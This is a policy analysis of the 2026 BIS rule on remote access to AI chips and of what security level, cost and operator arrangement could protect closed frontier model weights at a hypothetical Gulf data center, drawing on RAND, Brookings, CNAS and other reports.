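On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The new rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips but may be able to rent them in another country. BIS had allowed such rentals for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export.

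An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading one customer across several sites. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

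The rule also restores older license requirements for many countries and adds requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers based in the United States are exempt in those five countries, subject to reporting requirements, so BIS still relies on the operator's nationality as a safeguard.

Facility security has almost disappeared from the public discussion of the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's announcement, states that the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through remote access. It mentions no security standard for data centers, and neither does Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes. Checking who rents the chips does little to prevent the theft of weights stored on them.

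The future of the Validated End User program is less clear. It began with the separate October 2024 rule, so rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule does not by itself end it, but the detailed security guidelines came from the rescinded rule. Morrison Foerster lists only two parts of that rule as retained: an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips. The guidelines are therefore probably no longer in force, which would leave BIS to set security terms case by case, as it did in 2024.

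The rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still add security conditions. For now, a US developer no longer needs a license under ECCN 4E091 to copy its most advanced closed weights to a data center in the Gulf. The chips there may come with security terms, but the public can't see those terms or tell whether they protect the weights.

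## Which level a facility abroad could meet, and at what cost

A developer can use the same weight encryption, login rules and output limits in Abu Dhabi as in Virginia. Other protections depend partly on the host state.

| Area | What the operator controls | What the host state can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Encryption, updates, access rules, output limits | Legal orders to disclose data or change the system |
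| Building | Walls, locks, cameras, shielding | Inspections, armed response to an alarm |
| Staff | Training, supervision, two-person rules | Records for background checks, pressure on employees |
| Suppliers | Choice of chips, servers and software | Electricity, telecoms, customs checks, local repair firms |
| Possession | Backups, deletion of encryption keys | Seizure, defense against military attack |

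RAND's warning about host states concerns countries whose intelligence services have used state power at home, but the legal risk extends to other countries too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may have the power to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' legal and intelligence systems don't always match US interests.

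In RAND's classification of attackers, OC5 operations draw on infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. A host state starts with some of that access, since it can regulate the telecoms company, inspect the building and question the staff. An intelligence service that could manage only OC4 operations abroad may therefore come closer to OC5 at home. As a result, a data center can merit a lower security level against its host than against attackers from other countries.

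The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a response to alarms within 5 to 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its protected material. Abroad, the armed responders would probably be local police or soldiers, who take orders from the host state.

Other tenants can also be a risk. Shah, a former US national security official, advises companies with frontier AI systems to find out who rents the neighboring servers. Shah thinks a company that chooses Singapore or Kuala Lumpur purely on price could lose far more through stolen intellectual property or disruption than it saves.

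### How far technology and US operators can keep the host out

Confidential computing helps most against legal orders and corrupt administrators. If it works as intended and the developer controls the decryption keys, the people running the data center have no readable weights to hand over.

Confidential computing offers much less protection if the host can take the machines apart, because commercial versions are not designed to resist physical attack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also warns about attackers who measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals to work out its encryption keys. The paper says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and outside researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes stronger hardware protection for weights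 where confidential computing is insufficient, such as at highly sensitive national security sites.

A US operator can choose the staff, check customers and refuse improper requests. But its employees in the host country still have to obey local law, and they can be arrested for breaking it regardless of any promise made in Washington.

Remote shutdown works best against open seizure. If soldiers enter the building, the developer can withhold the keys and leave them with encrypted files. Shutdown does nothing about a copy already stolen, and a careful spy would give the developer no reason to use it. Shutting down a site also cuts off its customers, so a developer that depends heavily on one country may hesitate. Brookings warns that such dependence could give host states leverage over US decisions.

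None of these measures stops a missile or drone. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes also cut power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not withstand repeated attacks by cheap drones.

RAND's levels cover theft, so a site could meet SL4 and still be destroyed. An attack could also make theft easier, because firefighters and repair crews may need to enter rooms normally open to only a few vetted people.

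### Where frontier weights should be kept

Brookings describes the choice as deciding which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It has not yet proposed an answer or named a RAND level. Its project is supported by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that frontier training should stay in the United States or with close allies such as Australia and Britain. Training can produce unexpected and dangerous abilities, so Egan wants it done only where the United States trusts the government to manage them securely. Egan's precedent is Pine Gap, a top-secret US-Australian facility in the outback that dates from a 1966 treaty. Egan doesn't use RAND's scale, but a comparable AI site would need at least SL4, and probably SL5 for the most capable models.

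For other partners, Egan recommends "subfrontier" computing power with safeguards. In the UAE, these would include strong physical and digital security, with the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions as a baseline, which implies roughly SL3.

Limiting the computing power of a data center abroad does not keep frontier weights out of it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a data center too small to train a frontier model can still hold a copy. A government that wanted to allow only chips and less capable models abroad would need a separate restriction on weights, like the one in the former AI Diffusion Rule.

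The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, trusts American operators more. In countries that aren't close allies, it prefers US-run cloud services to direct chip sales because the operator can monitor use and revoke access. For high-risk destinations, it suggests FedRAMP High and other federal standards, including Defense Department building criteria. These resemble the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions, so a facility that met them would probably also reach SL3 and parts of SL4. However, IFP is mainly concerned with chip misuse and smuggling.

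Others worry more about the drawbacks of strict conditions. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. IFP, which would leave small exports almost unrestricted, adds that burdensome reporting may put off companies and foreign partners. Neither opposes security standards, but someone who put these concerns first might settle for ordinary commercial protection, around SL2.

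The lack of known thefts gives this view some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence about state attackers, since an intelligence service that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

Critics of the Gulf deals also object to concentrating data centers there. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) support working with Gulf states but oppose relying on them too heavily. They cite those governments' ties to China and interest in using AI for surveillance, as well as the region's instability. They would spread data centers across a broad group of democracies. Their argument doesn't imply a particular security level, but it does suggest that even a highly secure facility may be in the wrong place.

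The case for storing weights abroad depends largely on whether customers need them nearby. Brookings says that running models close to users can improve performance and reduce network costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the delay caused by distance is insignificant for most current uses, though it may matter more in future for robots or live translation. Many Gulf customers could therefore use a frontier model over the internet while its weights stayed elsewhere. Laws that require local processing are a stronger reason to move the weights, though they may apply only to some customers.

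### What higher security would cost

RAND's 2024 report doesn't estimate what its security levels would cost, and nobody else appears to have published a cost for each one. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the report's first author, Sella Nevo, comes closest. It proposes a two-to-three-year US program, coordinated across government, to make SL5 possible.

The program would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. The government would then build full-scale SL5 data centers with private partners and own them. Nevo estimates that these facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure appears to include the data centers themselves, so it doesn't show how much SL5 security would add to the cost.

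For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* estimates the ordinary yearly cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt site in ten countries, including the UAE, and published the cost of delays for the US version.

| Item | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale SL5 data centers | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo's proposed US construction program |
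| Ordinary ownership and operation | $8.5 million per megawatt a year | Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | Lost lifetime value of a 100-megawatt US site |
| Six-month delay | $353 million | Same site |
| One-year delay | $543 million | Same site |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million | Same site |
| Revenue at full capacity | Nearly $200 million a month | A 100-megawatt site when it first reaches full operation |

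At Epoch AI's rate, a 100-megawatt site would cost about $850 million a year, though smaller sites may cost more per megawatt. RAND recommends a 100-person security team for SL4. If each member cost $300,000 a year, the team would cost $30 million, or 3.5 percent of the site's annual cost. Spending on guards and security engineers is therefore unlikely to determine whether the project makes money.

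Output limits could determine which level a facility abroad can meet. Under RAND's SL4 cap, one copy of a one-terabyte model could send out about 12.5 billion tokens a year. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, those tokens would bring in $125,000. To match the revenue in the table, the site would need about 19,000 separately capped copies. A service open to the public would have to protect the weights another way or give up most of its income.

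Delay is the next largest drawback. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 22 months to build in the UAE and 24 in the United States, not counting any effect of the war with Iran. If special construction and staff vetting added three months in the UAE, it would lose its two-month advantage. IAPS says it is simpler and cheaper to include security features from the start than to add them later.

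Some security measures take up staff time. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding next to the weights, and researchers must have all code tested and signed before it runs there. Visiting repair technicians need a constant escort. No one has published an estimate of the lost working time.

Security measures can also interrupt service. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an attack. Shutting down the whole 100-megawatt site would cost nearly $200 million a month, or more than $6 million a day, so a manager who suspects a break-in but can't prove it has a strong reason to delay.

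RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a narrower starting point than a full SL5 training site. It is a data center that only runs models, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data travel in just one direction. RAND says an operator could build one with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it suits national security or emergency services better than a popular chatbot.

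### Who would make companies pay

Nevo argues that companies left to themselves will spend too little on security. They bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that don't.

Another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined how the government could change this. The researchers studied seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity, and compared four approaches.

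| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High |
| Approval for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues think mandatory standards have the best chance of protecting models from state attackers. But strict rules could slow innovation and favor large companies. They don't recommend one approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers expect frontier AI to become.

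The ratings concern US developers. Enforcement would be harder abroad because the mandatory approach includes inspections and government hacking tests, which would normally need the host state's consent. Export conditions could solve part of this problem.

### Four cases at one Gulf site

The ratings below are this report's analysis, not published findings. They apply RAND's benchmarks to a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in a Gulf state. Which security level the facility needs is also a judgment, because RAND leaves that decision to developers and governments.

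| Operator | Model | Level needed | Plausible level | What blocks the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Published | None for the weights, about SL2 for customer data | SL3 | Little reason to pay for SL4 |
| US cloud company | Closed frontier | SL4, or SL5 if the model could automate AI research | SL3 with some SL4 measures | Output limits, physical attacks on chips, the host's legal powers |
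| State-backed local firm | Published | None for the weights, about SL2 for customer data | SL2 | Little reason to pay for SL3, no vetting independent of the state |
| State-backed local firm | Closed frontier | SL4, or SL5 if the model could automate AI research | SL2, perhaps SL3, against outsiders; no reliable level against the host | The operator's ties to the host state |

If a model's weights are already public, their theft doesn't matter. The operator still has to protect customers' data, keep track of the chips and make sure nobody secretly alters the model's answers. The choice between a US and a local operator matters mainly because of these duties.

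To protect a closed frontier model at SL3, a developer renting space from a US cloud company would have to prevent that company from accessing the weights, because RAND's benchmark allows no outside service to access them. The developer would also need to meet SL3 in its own offices, which most frontier developers had probably not finished doing by May 2025, according to Thiergart's informal estimate. SL3 is therefore plausible for a well-run site, but it can't be assumed.

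Getting from there to SL4 would require chips that resist physical attack and a much smaller flow of output. The developer could limit output that much by serving only a few government or emergency users.

The local firm faces a more basic difficulty, because the people responsible for keeping the state out may work for someone who helps run that state. Egan notes that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. When a deal with Microsoft required G42 to give up its Chinese investments, they reportedly went to another fund he controls. This doesn't show that G42 would steal a model.

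Better locks and more guards wouldn't fix the conflict of interest inside the local firm, because the firm would control both. Having a US operator run the frontier servers would remove that conflict, but the building would still be on the host state's territory. The developer could avoid both problems by leaving the local firm to run published models and serving its frontier model from another country.
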